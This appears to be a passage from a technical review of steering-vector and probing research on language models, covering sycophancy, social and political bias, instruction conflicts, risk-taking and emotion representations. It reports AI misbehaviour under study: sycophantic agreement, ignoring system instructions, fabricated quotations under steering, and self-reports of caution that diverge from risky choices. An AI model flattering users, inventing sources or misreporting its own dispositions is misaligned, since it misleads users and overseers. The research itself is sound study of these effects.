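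| Gemma 2 27B | Targeted | −0.88 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Random (average of ten) | −0.15 | +3.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Targeted | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Skeptic | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Devil's Advocate | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Judge | −1.70 | −4.4 |
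| Qwen 3 32B | Random (average of ten) | −0.76 | −1.6 |

On the main measure, the three roles average 68% of the targeted vector's effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. The order reverses for the sycophancy rate, where the roles reach 103% of the vector's effect in Gemma but only 62% in Qwen. Qwen also responds strongly to random vectors on the main measure, so part of the 98% may come from disturbing the model, whatever the direction.

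The role vectors are nearly perpendicular to the targeted one, with cosines below 0.17 in absolute value. The targeted vector points towards sycophancy, so the researchers subtract it. In Gemma, the cosines for the three roles are zero or slightly positive, so adding a role vector either does not move the activation along the targeted direction or moves it slightly towards sycophancy. Sycophancy still falls, so most of the effect must come from the rest of the role vector, unless the small component along the targeted direction acts quite differently in combination with the rest.

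A vector with no special connection to sycophancy works almost as well as one built for it. This shows that there is more than one way to reduce agreement, but it doesn't count against separate mechanisms. Perpendicular vectors can have the same effect. For example, a later layer that adds two entries, x₁ + x₂, responds equally to (1, 0) and (0, 1). Kelkar and colleagues accordingly warn that geometric separation does not establish separate mechanisms. The same warning applies to the near-zero cosine between sycophantic and genuine agreement, so the selective steering results matter more than the angles.

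Kelkar and colleagues' experiment provides little evidence about selectivity because its main test contains only opinions, so there are no cases where the model should agree because the user is factually right. As a check, the researchers also gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims. Its answers contained the correct fact in all 16 cases with the Skeptic and Judge vectors, with the targeted vector, and without steering. This shows that the vectors don't make Qwen contradict users indiscriminately, but 16 easy claims could not reveal a side effect of a few percentage points.

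Vennemeyer and colleagues had anticipated a similar objection, that if sycophancy is several things, earlier researchers should not have been able to steer it with a single vector. They reply that a difference in means computed from mixed examples can overlap with several directions, citing Belrose's worst-case result. A coarse vector can therefore reduce both flattery and deference even if the model represents them separately. This answer works well for vectors made from sycophancy labels but less well for the role vectors, because Belrose's guarantee applies to the labels used to compute the vector, and a Skeptic vector's labels describe a role. The vector may still overlap with several directions that affect agreement, but no theorem guarantees it. The lack of a guarantee would also help explain why two other roles, Scientist and Contrarian, reduced sycophancy in Gemma when the researchers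 steered towards them, and in Qwen when they steered away.

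## Biased, neutral and partisan answers

Deference can be measured by comparing the answer a model gives after someone offers an opinion with the answer it gives when nobody does. Measuring social bias requires a different reference point, because a model's answers may reflect a stereotype whether or not the prompt encourages it. BBQ (Bias Benchmark for Question Answering), which Alicia Parrish and colleagues released in 2021, provides one by asking questions that the accompanying text often doesn't answer.

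### What BBQ counts as biased

In one question, a 58-year-old and a 28-year-old had a meeting scheduled for the next morning. The options for who forgot about it are the 58-year-old, the 28-year-old and "not enough information". The text doesn't identify who forgot, so "not enough information" is both neutral and correct. Choosing the 58-year-old is biased because it matches a stereotype about older people. Choosing the 28-year-old is just as wrong but goes against the stereotype.

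BBQ has 58,492 questions about bias in nine categories, such as age, religion and disability, and two combinations of them. In half the questions, including this one, the text doesn't give enough information to answer. In the other half it does, so "not enough information" is wrong. A model that always chose that option would never give a stereotyped answer, but it would be right only half the time.

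The benchmark also has a bias score, which uses only the answers that name someone:

s = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers that name someone) − 1

For open questions, the bias score is s multiplied by the share of wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 100 open questions and chooses the neutral option 60 times, the stereotyped person 30 times and the other person 10 times. Then s = 2 × 30/40 − 1 = 0.5, and the bias score is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, or 20%. A model that guesses at random scores about 0%, so a low bias score means little unless accuracy is high.

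### Steering only when a classifier detects bias

In *FairSteer*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers to detect biased answers in six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama, Vicuna and Mistral families. They recorded the activation at the last token and labelled it biased if the response was the stereotyped option and unbiased if it was the correct one. They added 10,266 exam questions from MMLU, all labelled unbiased, to keep the classifiers from reacting to features unrelated to bias.

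Validation accuracy was highest in the middle layers. In Mistral-7B it passed 90% at layer 14, and in every model it was still above 87% at the final layer. The researchers chose the best layer for each model, always between 13 and 15. In a PCA plot of layer 14 of Vicuna-13B, the biased and unbiased activations formed two visibly separate groups.

The researchers built the steering vector from 110 matched pairs of prompts, ten from each category of BBQ. In each pair, the same open question is followed by the letter of the neutral option in one prompt and the letter of the stereotyped option in the other. The vector is the average difference in activations, pointing from biased to neutral. Using more pairs had little effect, as one would expect when the two prompts are so alike. On 2,200 questions, Llama-2-13B was 44.9% accurate without steering and between 65% and 66% with it, whether the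 researchers used 10 pairs per category or 100.

When the model receives a question, the classifier first estimates the probability that the activation is unbiased. The researchers add the vector only if that probability is below 0.5, so activations that already look neutral stay as they are. The table compares this with adding the vector every time, using accuracy on BBQ without worked examples in the prompt:

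| Model | No steering (%) | Vector always added (%) | Vector added when the classifier fires (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32.2 | 39.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 48.6 | 52.8 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.0 | 62.2 | 90.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | 41.3 | 55.5 | 65.4 |
| Vicuna-13B | 63.7 | 55.5 | 77.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.2 | 59.8 | 73.4 |

(The paper prints the same accuracy and bias scores for both Vicuna models when the vector is always added, so one of those rows is probably a mistake.)

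Adding the vector every time lowers accuracy in three of the six models, even though it nearly eliminates the bias score on open questions. In Llama-3-8B, for example, that score falls from 13.6% to 0.7%. This would happen if the vector mostly pushed the model towards "not enough information", which would correct its answers to open questions but introduce errors on questions that have an answer. In the extreme case, every model would end up at 50% accuracy. The classifier would then help by withholding the vector on questions that the model was about to answer correctly.

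This explanation is plausible because each pair contrasts a neutral option with a person, so the difference between the two answers includes declining to answer as well as avoiding the stereotype. Pairs that contrasted the 58-year-old with the 28-year-old would isolate the stereotype. Reporting accuracy separately for the two halves of BBQ would show how much of the effect is abstention.

The gains with the classifier may also be inflated, because its training data probably included most of the test questions. Li and colleagues drew 58,492 examples from BBQ for the classifier's data, the size of the whole benchmark, and used four fifths of that data for training. MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.4 points, but the classifier had been trained on MMLU questions as examples where it should not fire. Two sets of science questions that were not in its training data are a better test, and accuracy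 on them fell by at most 0.2 points.

Other bias tests fit the abstention explanation fairly well. On UNQOVER, another set of questions whose accompanying text doesn't settle the answer, steering raised accuracy by 8 to 37 points. CrowS-Pairs offers no way to abstain, since it measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a similar one about another group. A model with no preference would score 50%. The six models scored 68% to 71%, and steering lowered this by only 0.4 to 1.5 points. When GPT-4 rated the models' free text for bias on a roughly 100-point scale, steering lowered the ratings by 0.2 to 6.1 points.

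### Similar vectors, different classifiers

Li and colleagues also trained a separate classifier and computed a vector for each category of bias in Llama-2-13B. The vectors were almost the same, with cosine similarities above 0.90. Yet a classifier that was over 90% accurate on its own category was less than 80% accurate on the others.

The researchers take the similar vectors as evidence that the model represents fairness the same way across social groups. The vectors would also be similar if they represented abstention, because the neutral option means the same thing in a question about age as in one about religion.

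The classifiers could fail to transfer for two reasons even if the categories share a direction. First, logistic regression adjusts its weights to cancel correlated noise, which probably differs between categories. Second, a classifier's threshold may not suit another category. If questions about religion all score a little higher than questions about age, a threshold fitted to age will be wrong for religion, even if the direction ranks the answers well within each category. Measuring AUROC, which needs no threshold, would distinguish these two explanations.

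### One vector for each kind of bias

In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) made a separate vector for each of eight kinds of bias in Mistral-7B: age, appearance, disability, gender, nationality, race, religion and socioeconomic status. Each vector came from 300 pairs of BBQ prompts that differed only in the final answer letter. The researchers also began each prompt by telling the model to consider the relevant kind of bias, which improved validation accuracy for six of the eight.

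They did not average the differences within pairs. Instead, they took the direction w of length 1 that maximises the total squared projection of those differences:

w = the unit vector that maximises Σ (d_i · w)²

where d_i is the difference for pair i. Because they do not subtract the mean difference first, w will usually lie close to it when the pairs agree on a direction.

To choose a layer, they measured how well logistic regression separated the two prompts of each pair. Separability jumped at layer 13 or 14 for every kind of bias. When they steered one layer at a time, validation accuracy also rose at layer 13, so they used layers 13 and 14. They then tuned the strength of each vector. On average, a coefficient of 1.6 worked best on the validation set.

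The next table gives average changes in percentage points, computed from the paper's results. Fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, used the same BBQ data as the vectors. Prompting means instructing the model to be fair and avoid stereotypes, and Self-Debias means having the model check its own candidate answers for bias.

| Method | BBQ | CLEAR-Bias | StereoSet | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
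| Steering vectors | +12.8 | +8.3 | +1.1 | −3.9 |
| Prompting | +8.9 | +5.2 | −3.2 | −16.3 |
| Self-Debias | +3.3 | +1.6 | – | −9.7 |
| Fine-tuning | +6.2 | +2.2 | +8.8 | −23.4 |

The vectors did best on BBQ, as expected, since they were built and tuned on it. CLEAR-Bias is a fairer test of transfer. It adds known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and measures how often the model avoids the stereotyped answer. The vectors raised this rate for all six kinds of bias tested.

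StereoSet instead measures the probability the model assigns to stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. Its score also rewards good language modelling, and 100 is ideal. The vectors raised the scores for gender and race by 4.3 and 3.0 points, but lowered the one for religion by 4.1. The religion vector was also the weakest on BBQ.

The drop from 12.8 points to about 1 suggests that the vectors capture a way of answering questions more than the associations behind the answers. A model can learn to decline the question about the meeting and still assign a higher probability to a sentence that describes an old person as forgetful. CrowS-Pairs, which also compares sentence probabilities, showed the same pattern. The BBQ data explain at most part of the drop, because fine-tuning on the same data gained 8.8 points on StereoSet. But fine-tuning also cut MMLU accuracy to 27.3%, close to the 25%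 expected from guessing, so it changed far more than bias.

The results on CLEAR-Bias are harder to explain by abstention alone, because in Siddique and colleagues' example the model has to say which of two couples made the guests uncomfortable, and neither option is neutral. But if refusing to choose counts as avoiding the stereotype, a vector that encourages abstention would improve these results too.

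An early experiment from 2024 suggests a link between bias and refusal. The experimenter steered Llama-2-7b-chat with vectors for gender, race and religious bias, built from StereoSet and some extra prompts. In t-SNE plots, activations for stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers separated fairly well, especially for gender and race. But adding the race or religion vector only made the model refuse, until the experimenter also subtracted a refusal vector. All three bias vectors had negative cosine similarity with the refusal vector.

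The three vectors were also more alike in the chat model than in the version without alignment tuning. Tuning may have trained the model to refuse all three kinds of bias, which would add the same component to each vector. The vectors' effects overlapped too, since steering with the race vector also produced biased text about gender and religion. This is only weak evidence about what tuning does, because the model is old and the outputs were only examples.

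### Reading political positions from attention heads

Political questions often have no neutral answer that everyone accepts, so researchers need another source of labels. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) uses the voting records of 552 American politicians. A standard measure called DW-NOMINATE turns these records into a score from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

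The researchers asked three 7-billion-parameter models for a statement by each politician, and started the reply with the politician's name and the words "said that". They recorded the output of every attention head. Llama-2-7b-chat has 1,024 heads, and they trained a separate linear probe on each to predict the politician's score, using ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum while penalising large weights.

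The best heads were mostly in the middle layers. Their probes explained about 80% of the variance in the scores of politicians held out of training, and non-linear probes did no better. Probes trained on shuffled scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.15 with them. (A rank correlation is 1 when two lists are in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated.)

The scores are public, so the models could have memorised them. To test for this, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts that named one of 400 news outlets. The predictions had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 with human ratings of each outlet's slant, so the probes detect something more general than memorised scores for politicians.

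The probe could still be detecting something simpler than a position on a scale. If it detected only a politician's party, and the two parties were equal in size with no overlap in scores, its rank correlation with the scores would be √3/2 ≈ 0.87. A high overall correlation therefore doesn't show that the model places moderates between the extremes. Correlations within each party would be a stricter test.

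For steering, the researchers added each probe's weights θ to its head's output x at every token:

x′ = x + ασθ

where σ is the typical spread of the head's activations and α sets the strength. They steered between 16 and 96 heads at once and generated 1,134 short essays on nine issues. GPT-4o rated how liberal or conservative each essay was, and its ratings agreed closely with those of ten people on a sample. The correlation between α and the rating was 0.61 in Llama, 0.40 in Mistral and 0.38 in Vicuna. Steering thus moved the essays in the intended direction on average, but much of the variation between them had other causes. It worked best on immigration and abortion and least well on free speech and trust in science, where Kim and colleagues suspect there is a narrower range of opinions to move between.

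Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, steered with directions of the same kind on other tasks. The directions worked well for detecting political bias in text but less well for simulating how people vote. Zhang infers that models represent ideology in several partly separate structures. So even within one political domain, a direction that works for one task may not be the one that matters for another.

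### Party language in tweets

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B. When asked directly, the model named the author's party correctly for 64.4% of the tweets. A logistic regression probe at layer 18 had an AUROC of 0.945, or 0.935 when cross-validated. If the same politicians' tweets appeared in both the training and test data, the probe's scores may partly reflect individual writing styles.

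The difference in means at the same layer had an AUROC of only 0.715. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to a d′ of about 0.8, compared with the 1.94 reported for the probe. The probe also uses just one direction, so this gap does not establish Tam's conclusion that the representation of party has more than one dimension, though the conclusion may be true. Correlated noise would be enough to produce the gap, as in the earlier two-entry example.

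A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, gives better evidence that the partisan direction has several components. Of the ten features with the most weight in predicting party, five each responded almost entirely to one party's tweets. One responded to complaints about taxes, immigration enforcement and censorship, and another to appeals to voting rights. The partisan direction seems to combine talking points that members of one party tend to use together.

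### More than one political axis

Talking points that occur together in American politics do not always do so elsewhere. France's National Front, usually described as far right, supported economic policies associated with the left. Hu, Yang and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, a study presented at the AAAI-26 conference, therefore split left and right into four dimensions:

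| Dimension | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority |
| Society | Progress | Tradition |

They built about 10,000 statements on 17 topics and tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each dimension they found a direction in three ways: the difference in means, the first principal component and a logistic regression probe. The table gives the accuracy of each method on held-out statements, using the best results over layers and averaging over the dimensions:

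| Model | Difference in means | First principal component | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-1B | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Llama3-3B | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-1B | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.95 |

Left and right are linearly separable in every model, including the smallest. The comparison between methods favors the probe, because the probe has a constant that sets its threshold, while the other two methods classify a statement by the sign of its dot product with the vector. If every activation has a positive dot product, such a method puts every statement in one class and scores 50%, even when the direction ranks the statements perfectly.

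In early layers, some concepts from opposite political sides were strongly correlated. At layer 8 of Llama3-8B, the principal-component vectors for economic equality (left) and civil authority (right) had a correlation of 0.85, which fell to −0.17 by layer 28. The two kinds of agreement in Vennemeyer and colleagues' models separated similarly in deeper layers. On questionnaire items from other sources, the separate probes stayed accurate, while a single left–right probe got worse.

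Hu and colleagues illustrate steering with examples rather than success rates. They asked Mistral-7B whether inheritance is a legitimate form of wealth and added the right-leaning vector at several layers. The useful range of strengths was narrow. At 1.5, the answer defended inheritance but digressed about everyone having access to financial resources. At 2 it was enthusiastic, and at 2.5 it broke down into repeated phrases such as "support agree agree".

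In another example, the researchers applied the logit lens to the last eight of Mistral-7B's 32 layers. This method converts an earlier layer's activation into likely next words as if it came from the final layer. With right-leaning steering, "negative" appeared as a likely next word for the effect of taxing the rich, but in the last two layers "subject" replaced it, which could begin a reply that the question is subjective. The researchers take this as a sign that a model's stated opinion can differ from its internal one. But they had inserted the internal opinion themselves through steering, so the example mainly shows that the last layers can override a steering vector.

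Separate directions also don't guarantee separate behaviour. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) changed the political framing of prompts instead of the activations, and the models' economic and social positions moved together. The study does not identify a mechanism, but a framing such as "answer as a conservative" could be a request for both changes at once.

### When training for truth changes political leaning

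Training on true and false statements can also shift a model's political preferences. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, studied reward models, which give each text a single score. Companies use these scores to train chatbots to give answers people prefer. Three existing reward models all gave higher average scores to left-leaning statements than to right-leaning ones on the same topics.

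Human preferences could explain that, so the researchers trained new reward models to score only truth. They used three sizes of the Pythia model with each of four datasets: TruthfulQA, claims based on Wikipedia, science questions, and simple facts and falsehoods written by language models. They then tested the reward models on 13,855 pairs of political statements that GPT-3.5 had written to match in topic, style and length.

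In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements had the higher average score, and the gap usually grew with model size. The gap also varied by topic. Left-leaning statements on labour unions scored about 0.23 higher than right-leaning ones, while right-leaning statements on the death penalty scored about 0.15 higher than left-leaning ones. These figures are the sum of the regression's overall effect and its effect for each topic.

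Fulay and colleagues tested whether political content in the datasets explained the lean. Such content made up about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets, and the lean remained after they removed it. They also tested whether true statements and left-leaning ones share a style, by training a simple model that used only short sequences of words. This model reproduced the lean on the generated facts but not consistently on the other three datasets. It could not have detected broader similarities, such as a scientific tone.

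Some of the left lean may reflect factual accuracy. A left-leaning statement about climate change can contain more accurate science than its right-leaning counterpart, and a reward model trained on truthfulness data should then prefer it. That explanation works less well for labour unions, where the disagreement is mostly about values.

The result is an example of a belief and a stance being entangled in the second sense, because training meant to change one also changed the other. It does not show that the model represents them along the same direction. The score might depend mostly on truth and slightly on something that correlates with political leaning. That second dependence would determine which of two political statements scores higher when both are equally true or neither is a factual claim.

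Steering can also change a model's accuracy along with its stance. Tam added the partisan probe direction to Llama-3.1-8B's activations as it completed 150 political prompts. When steered left, the model wrote that Medicare for All would be "more equitable and effective". When steered right, it called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed those words to a real Republican congressman, in a quotation that Tam could not trace. Other completions invented statements by doctors, politicians and columnists, usually from the side the model was steered toward.

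The invented quotations don't show that the partisan direction contains a falsehood component, because the perturbations were 15% to 30% of the activation's length, and a random vector of that size might also lead a model to invent quotations. Removing the direction also produced an invented byline. Steering didn't always move the stance as intended. The output opposed repealing Obamacare when the model was steered in either direction, and leftward steering produced a warning against adding judges to the Supreme Court.

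No study appears to have tested whether the truth direction and the political direction are separable in the same model. The test would need factual claims of four kinds, true and false ones that suit the left, and true and false ones that suit the right, in equal numbers. The balance is important. Suppose one entry of the activation is +1 for true claims and −1 for false ones, and another is +3 for left-leaning claims and −3 for right-leaning ones. If 60% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones lean left, the difference in means is

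v = (2, 1.2)

A false left-leaning claim scores −2 + 3.6 = 1.6 along v, and a true right-leaning one scores 2 − 3.6 = −1.6, even though the cosine between v and the pure truth direction is 0.86. With equal numbers of each kind of claim, v would be (2, 0), and every true claim would score higher than every false one.

The experimenter could then check whether the truth direction ranks true claims above false ones equally well on both sides, and whether adding it changes the model's answers to questions of pure opinion. Most of the materials exist, since Marks and Tegmark found truth directions in LLaMA-2 models and Kim and colleagues found political ones in LLaMA-2-Chat.

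## Distinctions that a probe can read but a vector may not move

Political steering mostly moved answers in the intended direction, though unevenly. In other cases, a probe separates two classes almost perfectly, but adding its direction to the activations barely changes the model's output. Experiments from 2026 on conflicting instructions, attitudes to risk and the mood of stories show how large this gap can be, and suggest ways to find out why a particular vector fails.

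### Which of two instructions wins

Developers give a chatbot standing instructions in a system message, which should normally take priority over conflicting requests from the user. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as "answer in JSON" (a data format) and "answer in plain prose". A short program checked which instruction each answer followed.

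Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10% of the conflicts. Every model followed the instructions at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict, so the instructions were not too hard.

The researchers recorded Llama's activation at the last token of the prompt and trained probes to predict which instruction the model would follow. At its best layer, the difference in means was 81% accurate, logistic regression 92% and the linear discriminant 97%, on data with equal numbers of each outcome. Llama follows some instructions more often than others, so a classifier given only the prompt's instructions, their phrasing and which one was in the system message reached 80%. The discriminant beat that baseline by 17 points and the difference in means by only 1.

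For steering, Balp-Straffon and colleagues used four conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". They generated 768 answers at each setting and measured

genuine system compliance = usable answers that follow the system message / all usable answers

An automatic filter excludes unusable answers, mainly text that has collapsed into repetition. The checking programs test only surface features, so broken text can pass. The tense checker counts past-tense verbs, so an endlessly repeated phrase can pass if it contains none. Under steering with one direction, 27.6% of all answers seemed to follow the system message, about twice the unsteered rate, but 98.3% of the answers were repetition loops.

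| Direction added | Genuine system compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.132 |
| Linear discriminant | 0.156 |
| Probe for a single conflict (α = 5) | 0.11 to 0.26 |
| Average of the four probes (α = 5) | 0.395 |
| Average of the four probes (α = 7) | 0.530 |

The discriminant separated the classes best at layer 12, but steering with it at that layer hardly changed which instruction won. One likely reason is that the discriminant pools the conflicts, so it can use clues about which conflict the prompt contains. Those clues help predict the winner without affecting it. The discriminant's correction for correlated noise may also have made it a worse steering vector.

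A probe trained on one conflict can't use clues about which conflict it is, and averaging four such probes may keep what they share and dilute the rest. But the average could also work by combining four separate directions, one for each conflict. If the probes were perpendicular and equally long, adding their rescaled average with α = 7 would push the activation 3.5 units along each. Each conflict could then respond to its own probe, with no common direction for "the system message wins". The researchers built and tested the average on the same four conflicts, so their results fit both explanations. Testing it on a fifth conflict would help decide between them. In two other models, probes trained on one category of instruction averaged only 50% and 56% accuracy on other categories, which is evidence against a common direction. The steering comparison also doesn't include a difference-in-means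 vector.

Unusable answers have to be excluded, but excluding them can inflate compliance. Suppose 13 of 100 answers follow the system message, and steering turns 60 of the others into loops without changing anything else. Compliance rises from 0.13 to 13/40 ≈ 0.33, although no answer has switched sides. A similar effect may have contributed to the overall compliance of 0.530. Each conflict has two versions, depending on which instruction is in the system message, so there are eight cases. Compliance exceeded 0.65 in six of them, including four with values of 0.97, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.67. If all eight cases counted equally, average compliance would be at least 0.59. The 0.530 is lower, which suggests that the filter removed more answers from the cases where steering seemed to work.

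Some usable answers also passed for the wrong reason. When the system message specified the present tense, one steered answer began, in the future tense, "You will not be able to find any practical ways to save ...". The checker counted this as compliance because it found no past tense.

### Paper losses and realised losses

When a share falls in price, its owner has a paper loss, which becomes a realised loss if they sell. People tend to take more risks after a paper loss and fewer after a realised one, which economists call the realisation effect. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested language models for this effect. They described earlier gains or losses to the model and asked how much it would bet next, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, and how risky a slot machine it would choose, from 1 to 5.

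The models' answers depended on the description, but not in the human pattern. For example, larger realised losses led to higher bets.

The researchers then computed a difference in means at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B from 756 matched pairs of prompts describing open and closed accounts. The closed account scored higher along this direction in 91% of 756 new pairs, and in 81% of 324 pairs that also asked for a bet or an investment. So Gemma's activations distinguish the two situations fairly well, including in the prompts used for steering.

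Walsh and Barkett added the direction at the last token. Positive strengths push towards "realised" and negative ones towards "paper":

| Strength | Mean change in bet (francs) | Mean change in risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.80 | +0.094 |
| 50 | +7.24 | +0.013 |
| 75 | +8.21 | −0.025 |
| 100 | +15.24 | −0.050 |
| 150 | +12.80 | −0.080 |

The median change was zero in every case. Bets rose slightly whichever way the researchers steered, so the rise probably comes from disturbing the model rather than from the meaning of the direction. The risk ratings fall steadily from the top of the table to the bottom, which could be a real effect, but they span only 0.17 points on a five-point scale, and the table gives no margins of error.

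Walsh and Barkett favour the explanation that the direction encodes whether an account is closed but has no connection to the process that produces the numbers. Those may instead come from default answers or figures in the prompt. Their other data support this explanation. Within matched pairs, the difference in score correlated at only 0.07 with the difference in the bet, so there was little sign that Gemma's bets depended on this information before steering.

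They also consider that the direction may represent a broader contrast between open and closed matters, and that using another layer, more tokens or several layers at once might work. They doubt that the vector was too weak, because a negative strength should then at least have reversed the effect. But a vector that is too weak would have no visible effect in either direction, so the lack of a reversal does not rule out that explanation.

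A further test makes the failure harder to interpret. The researchers asked Gemma directly whether each outcome was realised or on paper. Steering changed the share of "realised" answers from 14.0% to 19.8% at a strength of 100, and to 12.0% at −100. If the vector barely moves the judgement it was made for, its failure to move bets says little about how Gemma chooses them. (This test used a slightly different version of the direction, and some prompts contained the instructions twice.)

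### What a model says about risk and what it does

A vector that fails on one outcome may succeed on another. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, applied the same vectors while a model answered questionnaires and while it played games of risk. They compared nine ways of making a vector, in four families:

- instructions for a game, such as "Flip as many cards as possible" against a cautious version;
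- the model's own choices, by contrasting situations in which it took more or less risk;
- descriptions of a person who seeks or avoids risk;
- personality profiles that never mention risk, such as outgoing and careless against reserved and organised.

The four models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one game the model says how many of 32 cards it would turn over, knowing that some of them carry a large penalty. In the other it says how many times it would pump up a balloon that may burst. One questionnaire asks about risky activities and the other about general personality. The researchers took every answer from the model's probabilities. For the card game, the score is

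log P(more than 16 cards) − log P(16 cards or fewer)

They steered in both directions and measured the difference between the resulting scores. To judge its size, they divided it by the standard deviation of the differences that random vectors produced, and counted an effect only if it exceeded 3.5 of these units. The table shows the medians:

| Source of the vector | Games | Questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
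| Instructions for the game | 6.2 | 33.4 (risk), 6.9 (personality) |
| Own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of attitudes to risk | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from descriptions and profiles could make a model describe itself as a risk-taker, but they did not make it take risks in the games. They passed the threshold in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but in none of the 40 for the games. Vectors from the model's own choices passed it in all 16 combinations for the games.

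Instructions seemed to affect both, but much of their effect on the games came from wording about quantities. After the researchers removed twelve directions for such cues from the vectors, 32% of the effect remained, compared with 74% for the model's own choices.

Even the most effective vectors may not represent a willingness to take risks. In the card game, situations differ in the number of penalty cards and the size of the stakes, so the contrast between high and low choices partly captures how favourable the situation is. These vectors kept only 7% of their effect when applied to the other game, whereas a vector for general willingness to take risks would be expected to transfer better.

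The vectors for the games and those for the questionnaires were nearly perpendicular. Because angles alone can mislead, the researchers also removed from each vector everything it shared with the vectors for the other outcome, and 92% to 102% of the effects remained. They then combined one vector of each kind, reversing the sign of the questionnaire vector. In 69% to 89% of these tests, depending on the model, the questionnaire answers and the choices in the games moved in opposite directions. A model could thus report more caution while taking more risk, which would mislead anyone who used its self-description to predict its behaviour.

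Kocielnik and colleagues' results also suggest that Walsh and Barkett could next build a vector from Gemma's own high and low bets, to test whether steering at that layer can move its bets at all.

### A change that fades in later layers

Steering worked in *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), but a probe's direction was not enough on its own. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B a story one sentence at a time and asked it to rate the story so far on six emotions, such as happiness and sadness. Linear probes predicted these ratings from activations recorded before any question about emotions, with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

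Adding a probe's weights at a single layer did not change the ratings. Probes at other layers detected the intended emotion where the researchers had added it, but the change disappeared within a few layers. Bigelow and colleagues conclude that later layers corrected it. When they steered across a span of seven layers, the change persisted to the output.

The difference in means worked at a single layer. Its largest effect on the intended emotion was smaller than that of the probe weights, but it changed other emotions less. With either method, steering towards one emotion also changed others. For example, steering towards sadness also raised ratings of anger.

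### Checking for a correlate

A probe may detect a feature that usually accompanies the distinction but does not affect the model's behaviour. If so, changing that feature should change the probe's score but not the model's answers.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to judge factual statements deceptively and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into features. They ranked the features by how closely they matched the weights of a truth probe, and separately by how strongly they influenced the choice between "True" and "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

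Removing 16 features that ranked high both in the probe and in influence on the answer flipped 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only in the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. But the probe's score moved about five times as much when the researchers removed the probe-only features as when they removed the shared ones. The shared features were almost bound to flip more answers, because the researchers had chosen them partly for their influence on the answer. The weak effect of the probe-only features is more informative, since a probe's largest weights might seem the obvious place to intervene.

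A difference in means can pick up a correlate too. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) compared questions about real things with questions about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". In Gemma 2 2B, the difference in means separated them perfectly (AUROC 1.000), but steering with it made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. The researchers think this direction captured differences in how the prompts were built. Belrose's guarantee does not rule this out, because it covers only a linear readout that predicts the label. Steering instead with a direction built from the model's output weights for cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", cut invented answers from about 70% to 40%.

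Walsh and Barkett could test whether the probe relies on wording by using prompts where words that suggest an open or closed matter don't match whether the loss is final. If the probe fails on these prompts, it was relying on the wording.

### Checking whether the model uses the direction

A model can use information even when removing a direction that encodes it doesn't change the model's behaviour. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose the activation contains the same label twice, h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first entry. Removing that entry leaves (0, y). If later layers read the second entry, the behaviour stays the same even though it depends on the label.

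Jiang trained small models on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After removing the probe's direction, Jiang fitted a new probe, which was as accurate as the first in nearly every run. A sounder test is to keep removing directions until no linear probe can predict the label, then compare the model's loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, removing the label's directions reduced relative accuracy by 71% and 89%, while removing random directions reduced it by less than 3%.

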